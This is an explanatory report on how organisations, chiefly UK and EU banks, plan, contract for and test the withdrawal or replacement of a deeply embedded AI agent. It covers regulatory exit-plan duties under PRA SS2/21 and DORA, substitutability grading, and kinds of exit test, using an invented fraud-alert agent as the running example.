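# What a credible plan for withdrawing a deeply embedded AI agent requires

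## What does it mean to withdraw an AI agent, and when is one deeply embedded?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over several steps by using tools and taking actions in other systems. Organisations now give agents work that staff or ordinary software used to do, such as writing code, checking fraud alerts or answering customers. Withdrawing an agent means removing it from that work for good. An organisation may choose to do this, or it may have to because a government bans the product, the agent behaves unsafely, or its provider (the outside company that supplies the service, such as the developer of the agent's model) fails. The main real case so far is the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude in 2026. Banks have the longest experience of the general problem, since their supervisors require them to plan how they would leave an outside provider while keeping essential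 services running.

An AI agent is deeply embedded when removing it would interrupt essential work because the organisation has arranged its systems, records, workflows and staffing around it. Withdrawing such an agent is difficult, whereas removing one that summarises meeting notes disrupts very little.

### What an agent consists of

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes an agent as a system that runs in a loop. It perceives its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, and observes the result, repeating these steps until it reaches its goal or uses up its budget. A simple chatbot produces an answer and leaves any action to the reader.

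This section uses the invented example of a bank's agent that handles fraud alerts. For each alert, the agent looks up the customer's recent payments, compares them with the bank's rules, and then either closes the alert or blocks the card and passes the case to an investigator. A model, usually a large language model, does the reasoning. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, lists three other parts: instructions, which define the agent's role and limits; tools, which let it query a database or edit a file; and memory, which lets it draw on past interactions and stored facts. The organisation must also grant permissions, which determine what the agent may read and change, and run the software that connects these parts and keeps the agent working through its steps.

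The division between the model and the rest of the agent matters for withdrawal. A model on its own is stateless, meaning it carries nothing over from one request to the next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, calls everything around the model the scaffold, and treats an agent's behaviour as the joint product of the two. Anything the fraud agent has learned about the bank during use is therefore normally stored in the scaffold, which may or may not be on the bank's own computers. If the bank keeps the scaffold but changes the model, it can't assume the agent will behave as before.

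### Suspension, withdrawal and exit

Suppose the fraud agent starts blocking the cards of customers who are just on holiday. The bank switches it off on Monday, corrects its instructions and switches it on again on Wednesday. This is a suspension, because the bank stopped the agent intending to switch it on again. If the bank instead decides that its investigators will handle all alerts from now on, it has withdrawn the agent. Replacement is a withdrawal in which another system, such as an agent running on a different developer's model, takes over the work.

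The person who switches the agent off may not know whether this is a suspension or a withdrawal. A suspension becomes a withdrawal if the fault can't be fixed, and the alerts keep arriving in the meantime.

Exits from a provider also differ in how much warning the organisation gets. In a planned exit, which UK rules call a non-stressed exit, the organisation leaves by choice and on its own timetable. For example, a bank might find a better supplier, give six months' notice and run the old and new agents side by side until it trusts the new one. In a stressed exit, events force the move. The provider might become insolvent, with access ending within the week and nobody available to explain how to retrieve the agent's records. An exit plan documents how the organisation will stop relying on a provider while continuing the service that the provider supports, and it has to work in both kinds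 of exit. It usually names triggers, which are events or measured thresholds, set in advance, that start a decision to suspend or withdraw. A trigger could be the provider missing a payment to its creditors or a weekly error rate above an agreed figure.

### What has to keep running

The other half of the problem is the work itself, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from bank supervision. An important business service is one whose interruption could seriously harm customers, the firm or the financial system. Card payments are an obvious candidate. The fraud agent supports such a service, though it isn't one itself. If nobody deals with the alerts, cards stay blocked or fraud goes through.

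For each of these services, the firm sets an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it has decided is tolerable, usually stated as a length of time. If a bank can tolerate one day without fraud checks but needs three days to get an alternative working, it would exceed its tolerance by two days, however good the alternative is once it runs.

That alternative is the fallback, any arrangement that keeps the work going when the agent is unavailable. It may be another model, simpler software (such as a fixed rule that blocks every foreign payment above a certain sum) or people. When people take back the agent's work, the fallback is called a manual reversion. Substitutability is the broader judgement of how readily an organisation could replace a provider or system, given the alternatives on the market and the time, cost and difficulty of switching.

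### How far organisations now rely on agents

The most detailed recent figures for banks and other financial firms come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that two UK regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's news report on the results, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

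Firms depend on agents less than the headline number suggests. The same share, 80%, used agents to support decisions that people make. Some 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, as the fraud agent does, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms out of 105, had agents with broad autonomy. Enterprise productivity and coding agents were the most common types. No more than 9% were using agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. The regulators present the results as evidence only about the firms that took part, and firms with agents may well have been more likely to finish the long version of the questionnaire.

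Financial firms worldwide are experimenting with AI more than they are integrating it. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 52% of financial firms were already experimenting with agentic AI, according to the trade publication Retail Banker International. Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of the report, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, reports a "deep execution gap" between early experiments and integration across a whole institution, with most uses in back-office functions such as software engineering and data management.

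Outside finance, the scaling of agents varies greatly with an organisation's size. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. US Census Bureau figures to October 2026, charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026), show that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more staff use AI of any kind in some business function. The two surveys cover different questions and different firms, so McKinsey's 40% isn't a reliable estimate for all large companies.

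All of these numbers measure how much firms use agents, not how much they depend on them. A firm can lose fifty agents with only an afternoon's inconvenience, or be unable to process payments after losing one.

### Five ways in which an agent becomes embedded

An agent becomes embedded most visibly by taking over tasks. A bank can measure this by the share of fraud alerts that the agent closes with no person involved, and by asking who would pick up each of its tasks tomorrow. If the agent only advises investigators, they can keep working without it, though more slowly. Once it acts alone, every task needs a new owner before the work can resume. Removal takes even longer where the organisation has rebuilt the process around the agent, because there is no old process to go back to. Such rebuilding may be common among the keenest users. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the companies getting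 the most from AI fundamentally redesign their workflows rather than simply inserting AI into existing ones.

Connections to other systems are harder to see. The fraud agent reads from the payments database, writes to the customer record and sends cases to the investigators' queue, and perhaps a second agent reads what it wrote. An up-to-date inventory of the agent's tools, its login credentials and the systems that depend on its output would show these connections. If no inventory exists, the withdrawal has to start with making one. Engineers must then disconnect each link, connect the fallback in its place and test it. Coding agents create a less obvious dependency. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software product or feature because they could build it with such agents. No outside vendor maintains that software, so if the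 organisation relied on the same agent for upkeep, withdrawing the agent leaves the software without a maintainer.

An agent's instructions and memory grow with use. Over a year, staff add a sentence about a customer who travels every month and an exception for a particular kind of merchant, until the agent's files hold working knowledge that the bank has written down nowhere else. The length and age of the instructions partly indicate how much has built up, but a better check is to start a fresh agent with only the bank's official procedures and see how much worse it does. Recovering this knowledge takes time even with the provider's help, which may not be available in a stressed exit. The format can also make recovery harder. *Agentic Software* (2026), which sets out a formal model of agents, lists a vector store as the usual long-term memory. A vector store is a database that holds text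 as lists of numbers so that the agent can search it by meaning. Different models compute different numbers, so a new system may have to process the original texts again, if the bank still has them.

The staffing signs of a deeply embedded agent would be the number of employees who handled fraud alerts themselves within the past year, the posts that the bank has left empty, and the time a trained person now needs for one case. An organisation can rent more computing power in an hour, but recruiting and training forty investigators takes far longer than a week. So far there is little evidence of large staff losses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The executives expected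 AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. In McKinsey's later survey, 39% of respondents expected AI-related staff cuts at their organisation within a year, but the share who expected declines in the previous year's survey was about double the share who now report them. Both surveys measure jobs across whole firms, so they could easily miss the disappearance of one small team. Headcounts also don't measure skill, which may fade in people who keep their posts but stop doing the work.

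Approvals and certifications can bind an organisation to one model even when everything else is ready for a replacement. A security authority may have cleared a named model for a restricted network, or a bank's internal reviewers may have validated one version for one purpose. The organisation can check for this in the paperwork. If it names a model and version, a successor needs new paperwork. Extra engineers do little to shorten the wait for approval, because the reviewers set the pace.

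Some of these delays can overlap. A bank can retrain investigators while its engineers rebuild connections, but it can't get approval for a new agent until that agent has its connections and instructions and has passed its tests. The bank therefore has to estimate removal time from the longest chain of dependent steps. If it looks only at how fast it can switch to another model, it will tend to guess too low.

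### How an agent resembles an outsourced service, and where it differs

Banks already know much of this from outsourcing their call centres or data storage. An outside company controls something the bank needs, but the bank still answers to customers and supervisors for the result. Agents put banks in the same position. McKenzie (2026) argues in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems they did not design and have no real insight into. The law firm Burges Salmon notes in *An eye on AI in financial services* that friction between financial firms and vendors over accountability remains unresolved, and that the established regulatory standard holds the firms accountable.

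The UK survey supports the comparison. DIGIT reported that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems firms reported, but 53% of those firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of the reported relationships with suppliers of those services. An agent and its fallback may therefore run on the same company's computers even if they come from different developers, and an outage there would disable both.

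The comparison weakens because an agent acts inside the organisation's own systems and nobody has written out its steps beforehand. *Agentic Software* describes an agent's decision logic as "generated at runtime", whereas ordinary software follows logic that programmers fixed in advance. Staff at an outsourced call centre also use judgement, but they work at human speed and under supervisors who can ask them what they did. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent's unexpected action may be difficult to spot in real time, and that the trouble can compound as the agent continues to act. A bank that removes its fraud agent may therefore have to find and undo the agent's past actions, which is rarely part of leaving a data-storage company.

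An agent can also change while its contract, instructions and tools stay the same. The model and the scaffold together produce its behaviour, so a provider that updates the model changes the agent. *Agents of Change* (2026), by the trade association techUK, lists "behavioural drift" among the governance problems that financial firms are now working through. An exit plan's comparison between the agent and its fallback therefore goes out of date, possibly without anyone at the bank having changed either.

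The last difference is that an agent's provider may have no staff who know how to do the work. Outsourcing to a call-centre company also moves work away from a bank's own staff, but the company employs people who know the job. If the bank falls out with the company, it can try to hire those people or find a competitor with similar staff. With an agent, the bank may not have these options, and if it has also let its own investigators go, it can't return to doing the work manually. It may discover this only when it needs them.

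## What must a bank plan before it depends on an outside provider?

Bank supervisors want firms to find out, before signing a contract with a provider, whether they could leave it. The main UK text is SS2/21, a statement of what the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects from firms that use outside providers. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Chapter 10 of the statement covers business continuity and exit plans.

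The PRA first published the statement in March 2021. The latest version, the PRA's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2026), takes effect on 18 March 2027. According to the PRA's *PS7/26* (2026), the accompanying policy document, the changes concern how firms identify and report their most important outside arrangements. The exit chapter is unchanged, so banks with sound exit plans do not need to rewrite them.

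A supervisory statement explains how the PRA expects firms to comply with binding rules, such as the duty to test whether they can keep important business services within their impact tolerances. The statement is not itself a rule, but a bank would be unwise to treat it as optional, because the PRA can use its statutory powers if a proposed outsourcing arrangement threatens the PRA's objectives.

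### Which services need an exit plan

The PRA expects an exit plan for every material outsourcing arrangement. It defines outsourcing as a provider performing a process, service or activity that the firm would otherwise perform itself. An arrangement is material if its failure would cast serious doubt on whether the firm still meets the conditions of its authorisation or the PRA's fundamental rules. In a 2021 policy document explaining its reasoning, the PRA adds that any outsourcing that supports an important business service should count as material.

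The fraud agent from the previous section supports card payments, so it would pass that test. It would probably also meet several criteria in the 2026 version, under which a firm should classify a service as material if the provider receives confidential data or has privileged access to key IT systems, or if the firm needs the service on time to stay within an impact tolerance. The PRA's new list of examples includes AI models for trading. Website traffic monitors and similar analytical tools generally fall outside it.

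Not every agent clearly counts as outsourcing. The PRA lists "off-the-shelf" machine-learning models among the purchases that may fall outside the definition. A bank that buys a complete alert-handling service has plainly outsourced the work, but one that licenses a model and builds the agent around it could argue that it has only bought a product and that the exit chapter doesn't apply. That argument would make little practical difference, because the PRA expects firms to assess the importance and risks of all outside arrangements, whatever their label. In *SS2/21*, the version that applies until March 2027, the PRA asks for controls on a material purchase that are as robust as those on equally important outsourcing. A bank would therefore struggle to justify having no exit plan for a model on which its card payments depend.

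An arrangement's importance can also change after the contract begins. The bank might at first use the agent only to advise its investigators, then a year later let it close alerts alone. The PRA expects firms to reassess an arrangement at scheduled reviews, when they plan to use or depend on it more, and when the provider's ownership or finances change significantly. A firm that expects an arrangement to become material should be ready to meet all the expectations by the time it does. The bank would therefore need the exit plan before it lets the fraud agent act alone.

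As one of the criteria for judging materiality, the PRA expects a firm to consider whether it could replace the provider or take the service back, and to estimate the cost, risk, time and operational impact in both planned and stressed exits. A bank therefore has to think about how it would remove an agent before it can classify the agent as unimportant.

Once a firm concludes that an arrangement is material, it must generally notify the PRA before entering into or significantly changing it. Under the 2026 rules, this duty covers material arrangements of all kinds, though overseas banks' UK branches and the smallest credit unions are exempt. The notification gives supervisors a chance to object while the firm can still change its mind, but it is not a request for approval.

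### Starting before the signature

The PRA expects a firm to start work on its exit plan as soon as it has judged a planned arrangement to be material. During the consultation on the original statement, eight respondents asked when in the life of a contract they should write and test their plans. Several said they could start writing early but could hardly run a full test before signing. The PRA responded that, before the contract takes effect, the firm should work out what an effective stressed exit would involve and use this to write the plan. It should then test the plan as soon as practically possible.

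Starting early saves effort because the bank is already comparing suppliers. It can record which losing bidders could serve as a back-up and how long each would need to take over. It can also identify the data it would need first in an emergency, which for the fraud agent might be the open alerts, the cards blocked in the past week and the current version of the agent's instructions. The bank also has more bargaining power before it signs, which it will need to secure the contract terms discussed below.

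Sometimes a firm can't find a back-up provider. The PRA allows for this, but the firm still needs a plan and must find other arrangements that would keep the important business service within its impact tolerance.

### Continuity first, exit as a last resort

Most interruptions don't call for an exit. If the provider's data centre loses power for two hours, it makes more sense to switch to another data centre than to abandon the provider, which would make things worse. The PRA therefore expects banks to have a business continuity plan as well as an exit plan for each material outsourcing arrangement. It describes the stressed exit as a last resort for disruption that other continuity measures can't manage, such as the provider's insolvency.

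For cloud services, the other measures include using data centres in several regions, combining the firm's own computers with the provider's, having a back-up vendor, and being able to bring data or applications back to the firm's premises. The PRA does not rank these measures, but its expectations depend on the firm. It may expect a large bank that wants to move its core banking platform to the cloud to adopt one or more of the most resilient options available, while a small firm doing the same could use something simpler.

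One respondent to the consultation argued that the cloud is so resilient that banks don't need a full exit plan. The PRA disagreed and kept the requirement for all material outsourcing, including cloud services. This seems right, because spreading a service over five data centres protects a bank against a fire in one but not against the failure of the company that runs all five.

### Choosing a way out

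The PRA has no preferred method of exit and says its focus is on the outcome, which is that the firm continues to provide its important business services. The firm has to identify viable forms of exit and give serious thought to those that best protect its operations. It may bring the service back in-house, transfer it to another provider or use any other method that works. Two respondents read the draft as favouring services that can move easily between clouds, and the PRA clarified that it had no such preference. Three others objected to a draft expectation that firms consider all potentially viable forms of exit, and the PRA made that wording more proportionate.

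This freedom makes the standard harder to meet in one respect, because a firm can't satisfy it just by naming a method. Suppose a bank can tolerate one day without fraud checks, and estimates that connecting and testing another developer's agent would take ten days and retraining enough investigators would take three weeks. Both are viable forms of exit, but either would leave the bank well outside its tolerance.

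The PRA says firms should consider temporary measures that would keep the service going after a disruption or a stressed exit, even if these would be unsuitable in the long term. The bank might keep a fixed rule that blocks large foreign payments, ready to switch on within four hours. Over several months the rule would annoy too many honest customers, but the bank needs it for only ten days. The rule would keep the bank within its tolerance for disruption if that tolerance covers only missing fraud checks, but it may itself cause a breach if the tolerance also counts customers who can't pay for a hotel.

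An alternative provider may also depend on the same subcontractor as the first, such as a cloud company. The PRA warns of this kind of concentration among unconnected providers. Switching providers won't help if that subcontractor causes the problem.

A bank's competitors may also be trying to leave the same provider. In a 2019 review of insurers' plans for the failure of the companies that administered their policies, the PRA said it was good practice to propose acting together with other insurers that used the same company. Exit plans that are each reasonable can still all fail if they rely on spare capacity at the same alternative supplier. Many of the 17 respondents who commented on this wider problem told the PRA that a single firm can do little about it, and several thought regulators were better placed to assess it.

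### Triggers, costs and staff

The PRA expects firms to define in advance the performance and risk indicators that may trigger an exit. For the fraud agent, these could include the share of alerts it closes wrongly, its hours of downtime each month and the provider's credit rating.

Some of the PRA's examples of reasons to end a contract involve the provider's subcontractors, with which the bank has no contract. A provider might take on a subcontractor with a history of data breaches without telling the bank. A subcontractor might enter insolvency proceedings, or repeatedly cause the provider to miss its agreed service levels. The bank can't observe most of this itself, so unless the provider has a duty to report it, the bank may never learn that it has a reason to end the contract. The PRA therefore expects the contract to require the provider to report developments that could affect its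 service and to give notice of important changes among its subcontractors.

Firms also need to estimate the money, people and time that each kind of exit would take. According to the PRA's 2019 review of insurers, a good estimate for taking policy administration back in-house would consider whether the insurer needed more staff, where they would sit, and whether it had the infrastructure to support them. The PRA also looked for evidence that insurers had tested their key assumptions. By the same standard, a bank that plans for forty investigators to take back the fraud agent's alerts has to identify them and list their present jobs and the date each last handled an alert.

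Outsourcing can gradually reduce the staff such a plan relies on. The PRA warns firms against becoming "empty shells" that have outsourced so much that they no longer meet the conditions of their authorisation. Those conditions include having appropriate non-financial resources, which include people and skills. The warning is general and sets no minimum number of people who must still know how to do a particular job. A bank could keep enough experts to oversee its fraud agent but far too few to replace it.

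### Who decides, and what counts as success

The PRA expects firms to assign clear responsibilities for the plan, including who signs off the plan and its updates and who decides whether to activate it. A larger firm may set up a team from the affected business lines, control functions and technical staff, chaired by a senior manager. The good practices from the 2019 review include a list of named contacts who would carry out the plan. The board and senior managers can't outsource their responsibility for the outcome.

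Firms should also define a successful exit in measurable terms, such as cost, functionality, time and the impact tolerance. To use invented figures, the bank could commit to having the fixed rule running within four hours and the replacement agent handling 95% of alerts within ten days, at a cost below £2 million. Anyone could check afterwards whether the bank had met these targets, whereas a goal such as "transfer the alerts to another provider in an orderly way" is too vague to measure.

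Plans go out of date, so the PRA expects periodic reviews. Most of the reasons it gives as examples are developments that could make leaving easier, such as new alternative providers or better tools for moving data, though it also mentions changes to the firm's own business requirements. With agents, the changes that make leaving harder deserve at least as much attention. A plan written in January may be useless in December if the bank has since connected the agent to four more systems and cut the team that was supposed to replace it.

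### The EU's version

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes similar duties law. It governs how financial firms manage their information and communication technology (ICT), including technology that others supply. It uses the term "critical or important function" where the PRA uses "material outsourcing". DORA defines ICT services broadly, as digital and data services that a firm receives on an ongoing basis, so it very likely applies to a bank that subscribes to a hosted model.

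The European Union's *Article 28 General principles* (2022) requires an exit strategy for every ICT service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must take account of five kinds of risk:

- the provider may fail;
- the quality of its service may deteriorate;
- inappropriate or failed service may disrupt the firm's business;
- a material risk may arise to the appropriate and continuous deployment of the service;
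- the firm may end the contract on one of the grounds that DORA lists.

Deteriorating quality is particularly relevant to agents, because a model update can make their work worse even without an insolvency or outage. The PRA asks firms to allow in their continuity plans for outsourced services deteriorating to an unacceptable level.

DORA requires firms to be able to leave a provider without disrupting their business, limiting their compliance with regulation or harming the continuity and quality of their services to clients. Read literally, this is stricter than the UK standard. A UK bank with a one-day tolerance may lose its fraud checks for several hours during an exit and still meet that standard, whereas DORA makes no express allowance for such a gap. It is hard to see how any bank could guarantee an exit without disruption from a provider that had collapsed overnight. DORA seems to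 be written with some disruption in mind, since it also requires contingency measures to maintain business continuity. It also lets the extent of testing vary with the firm's size and risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) adds detail and is equally binding. Article 10 requires a documented exit plan, periodically reviewed and tested, for each contract that supports a critical or important function. The plan must account for unforeseen and persistent interruptions, inappropriate or failed service, and unexpected termination of the contract. It must also be realistic, feasible, and based on plausible scenarios and reasonable assumptions.

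Article 10 also requires the exit timetable to be compatible with the exit and termination terms in the contract. If the provider may leave on 30 days' notice and the bank needs 90 days to move, the plan fails. The bank must then negotiate more time or find a faster way to move.

Neither Article 10 nor the list of five risks mentions a government ban on a provider, but other provisions cover related risks. The European Commission requires firms to consider, before signing a contract, whether a provider's location in a non-EU country raises the risk of embargoes or sanctions that would stop it from delivering the service. The PRA asks firms to include political risks in the provider's jurisdiction in their continuity plans where relevant. Both provisions concern the country where the provider is based, so a bank would have to extend them on its own initiative to cover a ban by its own government.

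### Guidance from the ECB and US regulators

The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, finalised a guide on outsourcing cloud services in July 2025. The guide explains what ECB supervisors expect under DORA and gives examples of good practice, but it imposes no legally binding requirements (ECB, 2025). Jones Day's *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (2025) still advises banks to reduce enforcement risk by drafting or refreshing exit strategies for all critical or important cloud services and obtaining independent verification that they are feasible. The guide may also influence smaller institutions, as PayTechLaw, in *ECB Guide on Cloud Outsourcing*, expects Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, to refine its own expectations in response.

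In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued nonbinding joint guidance on third-party relationships in June 2023. It covers planning, provider selection, contracts, monitoring and termination. Like the UK statement, it advises banks to consider switching providers or bringing the work back in-house, and the time and resources either would take. It also addresses data the provider still holds and connections that remain open after the contract ends. This matters for an agent with login credentials to a bank's payment systems.

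### Contract rights that make an exit possible

A bank can leave on its own terms only if the contract lets it. DORA requires that a firm be able to terminate an ICT contract on any of four grounds:

- a significant breach of law or of the contract by the provider;
- circumstances that could alter the provider's performance, including material changes to the arrangement or to the provider's situation;
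- evidence of weaknesses in how the provider manages ICT risk, especially the security of data;
- conditions under which the supervisor can no longer supervise the firm effectively.

A bank might use the second ground if the provider replaced the model behind the bank's agent and the results got worse, though the bank would have to show that the change could affect the service. The PRA, which is a little more flexible, expects termination rights in every material outsourcing contract but lets firms limit them to serious cases, such as material breaches, risks beyond the firm's tolerance, or problems that the provider fails to report and fix in time.

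The bank also has to get its data back. The PRA expects contracts to ensure that a firm can promptly access its own data if the provider becomes insolvent or closes. Article 30 of the European Union's DORA requires contracts to cover access, recovery and return of data "in an easily accessible format", both in those cases and whenever the contract is terminated. Both texts leave room for dispute over an agent's data. Customer records clearly belong to the bank, but it may be less obvious who owns the notes that the agent has stored in its memory or the logs of its past decisions. If these are on the provider's computers, the bank should name them in the contract.

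A right to continued service gives a bank time to move away from a provider. DORA requires contracts for critical or important functions to set an adequate transition period, during which the provider keeps delivering the service while the firm moves to another provider or brings the work in-house. The length must suit the complexity of the service. The PRA suggests contractual arrangements that allow continued use for a time after termination, but it doesn't require a fixed transition period.

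It also suggests escrow, in which a neutral third party holds something the customer would need, typically a program's source code, and releases it after an agreed event such as the provider's insolvency. The PRA does not require escrow or favour it over other options. Its value depends on whether the customer can use what is released. Source code is of little help to a bank that has neither engineers to maintain it nor computers to run it.

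Step-in rights go further by letting the customer run the service for a time. They make most sense when the provider has a separate team and systems for that customer, because the bank's managers could then direct the same people on the same equipment. The good practices that the PRA found in 2019 included an awareness of how difficult step-in becomes where services are shared. If one team serves twenty insurers, no single insurer can take charge of it without affecting the other nineteen. The difficulty would be extreme for a model that a developer supplies to thousands of customers from the same computers. The PRA also commended a clause that transfers the provider's employees to the insurer under UK employment law. This helps only if those employees know the work, and an AI developer's employees may not.

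Smaller firms may not get these terms. Seven respondents told the PRA that negotiating with dominant suppliers is hard, and one suggested that the PRA should therefore expect less. The PRA refused, holding that weak bargaining power doesn't justify accepting terms that fall short of legal or regulatory expectations. It asked firms to inform it when a provider won't agree to the terms they need. It also acknowledged that it can address its expectations only to the firms it regulates, so providers can still refuse those terms.

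The European Union has partly closed that gap. Under DORA, European supervisors can designate a technology provider as critical, based partly on how hard it would be to replace. They consider whether real alternatives exist and how much cost, time and risk a migration would involve. A supervisor then examines the provider directly, including whether its customers can move their data and applications elsewhere. This oversight covers only designated providers.

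Even with a complete set of contractual rights, a bank cannot rely on a transition clause unless the provider still has the money, staff and legal permission to keep serving it. An insolvent provider may have none of these, and a government ban can make continued service unlawful overnight. In either case, the bank may have a valid claim for breach of contract but still need another way to check that day's payments.

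## How do banks test whether a provider can be replaced?

Banks first judge on paper how hard a provider would be to replace. They then test parts of the exit plan, because its figures for time and cost are guesses until somebody has tried the steps.

### Grading a provider

The EU has turned the paper assessment into a form. Financial firms covered by DORA must keep a register of their ICT contracts, and Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956 sets out its fields. For services that support a critical or important function, firms must choose answers from fixed lists. The last column of this table gives invented answers for the bank with the fraud agent.

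| What the firm reports | Permitted answers | Fraud agent |
|---|---|---|
| How easily another provider could perform the service | Not substitutable; highly complex; medium complexity; easily substitutable | Highly complex |
| Reason, if the firm chose either of the two hardest grades | No real alternatives; difficult migration; both | Difficult migration |
| Whether an exit plan exists | Yes; no | Yes |
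| How hard it would be to take the service back in-house | Easy; difficult; highly complex | Difficult |
| Impact of stopping the service | Low; medium; high; not assessed | High |
| Whether the firm has identified alternative providers | Yes; no; not assessed | Yes |

When a provider is graded hard to replace, the bank's options depend on the reason. Its engineers can make the service easier to move if migration is the obstacle, but they can't create another supplier if the market has only one capable of doing the work.

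The form has two weaknesses as evidence that a bank could leave its provider. It has a field for whether an exit plan exists but none for whether anyone has tested it, so a bank that has rehearsed its plan and one whose plan nobody has read both answer "yes". Firms also write their own definitions of the grades, in a separate part of the register, so one bank may use "medium complexity" for what another calls "highly complex".

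To reach a grade, a bank has to look at the alternatives and the work of moving to them. The ECB (2025) recommends keeping a list of qualified alternative providers, updating it through market reviews, and using technical analysis to estimate how long a move would take. It also suggests technologies that make software easier to move, such as containers, which package a program with what it needs to run on another company's computers. A bank could put its agent's scaffold in a container, but if it only rents access to the model, it has no copy to include.

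Any one factor can make a provider hard to replace. Suppose three other developers would supply the fraud agent's model at a similar price. The service is still hard to replace if two years of the agent's notes are stored in the current provider's system and only four people at the bank can judge whether a new agent's decisions are sensible. An average score across alternatives, cost, time, staff and data would hide this problem, so the bank should base its grade on the worst obstacle.

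The in-house option needs similar care, because for an agent it could mean either running an openly available model on the bank's own computers or handing the alerts back to investigators. The register has a single field for both, even though the bank might have the computers but not the investigators.

### Five kinds of test, from desk to live service

The PRA's chapter *Business continuity and exit plans* doesn't prescribe a particular test. It says the extent and nature of testing will vary with the arrangement and the plan. The usual options range from reading the plan to moving real work, and the closer a test comes to moving real work, the more it costs and the more risk it carries.

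A desk review is the cheapest test. Someone who didn't write the plan compares it with the contract, the list of connected systems and the staff directory. For the fraud agent, the reviewer might find that the plan omits a system connected last month, or that three of the named investigators have left the bank. A desk review can show that a plan is inconsistent or out of date, but not that any step works.

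In a walk-through, the people named in the plan work through a scenario together. For example, the provider's administrators might announce on Monday morning that access will end on Friday. Each person explains what they would do and in what order. They may discover that two teams each expect the other to cancel the agent's login credentials, or that the only manager who can activate the plan is on holiday. But because nobody exports a file or connects a system, the exercise doesn't test whether a job would take the two days an engineer estimates.

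A data-recovery test replaces some of those estimates with measurements. The bank loads the agent's instructions, stored notes and open alerts into a system that the provider doesn't control, then checks that nothing is missing. The PRA says, for example, that a firm that keeps copies of its cloud data elsewhere may focus its testing on whether the two sets still match. To test a stressed exit, the bank should start from the copy it already holds, since the provider's export tool may have stopped working. A successful test shows that the bank has the data and can read it, but the fallback may still be unable to do the work, for instance because investigators can't find the right note among 40,000.

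In a parallel run, the fallback processes the same alerts as the agent for two weeks without touching any customer's card, and the bank compares their decisions. If the fallback is another model, this resembles the replay and shadow tests that engineers use when they change models. If the fallback is a team of people, investigators have to spend hours on alerts that the agent is also handling. The comparison measures speed and quality on genuine cases. It doesn't show whether the fallback can block a card, and it may not reveal that the fallback relies on records the old agent is still producing.

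The most realistic of the five is a partial live switch. The bank might send 5% of its alerts to the fallback and let it act on them. This tests permissions, connections and staff together. Blocking all contact with the old provider for those alerts would make the test more realistic, because any forgotten dependency would then cause a visible failure. Even so, handling 5% of alerts for a week doesn't prove that the fallback could handle all of them for a month. Mistakes also affect real customers. The PRA expects firms to take reasonable steps to manage risks that the testing creates, such as data theft.

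Banks that run the more demanding tests still need the simpler ones. For example, a flawless live switch wouldn't reveal that the provider can cancel the contract with less notice than the full move requires.

### Why a disaster-recovery test isn't an exit test

Banks already run many tests that look like exit tests. In a disaster-recovery test, a cloud provider might shut down one data centre and move the bank's service to another. The ECB advises that these tests cover the failure of a component, a site and a whole region, and notes that DORA requires testing at least yearly. The ECB also advises banks to assess the provider's recovery plans and tests rather than relying only on certificates.

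During such a test, the bank keeps the same provider, contract, software and user accounts, so it doesn't try any of the steps needed to leave. The ECB notes that a cloud provider has the technical ability to cut off any customer at any time and prevent the customer or another provider from resuming the service. The ECB says it is good practice for banks to plan for this and to keep access to the data needed to run the service.

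A respondent to the ECB's consultation on the guide objected that a cloud outage is temporary, whereas an exit ends the business relationship. A bank therefore cannot learn from a successful disaster-recovery test how long it would take to move to another provider.

### What supervisors and industry have found

There is little public evidence on how well banks' exit plans perform in tests. The best-known supervisory exercise in the UK is the PRA's 2019 review of insurers, which the PRA published as a list of good practices. Besides those already described, the list includes planning for a range of scenarios, such as the provider failing operationally or entering administration. The PRA doesn't say in the list how many insurers did these things, so the list is a useful guide to planning but doesn't show how common these practices are.

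A commentary published by UK Finance, the banking trade body, is more critical, though its views are not necessarily those of the organisation. It says that many firms still struggle to show that their stressed exit plans can keep important business services within impact tolerances, often because they have an incomplete picture of their own systems, including data flows, connections and the provider's subcontractors. Some providers won't share the technical details firms need to fill the gaps. The commentary also says that supplier failure and concentration "remain under-tested across the industry", and that some firms can't outsource until they show that they have tested exit plans.

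The commentary contains no figures, but older survey data make its account plausible. *PRA SS2/21*, by Burgess, Rauof and colleagues, reports a July 2021 survey of 22 UK Finance members, in which 32% described themselves as non-compliant with the PRA's new expectations on exit. At least another 50% were only partially compliant. Exit and the management of subcontractors tied for last place among the seven topics covered. The sample was small and the firms still had eight months before the March 2022 deadline, so the result mostly shows where they expected the hardest work. In a second survey of 32 members just before the deadline, 31% were on track to comply fully with the whole statement in time.

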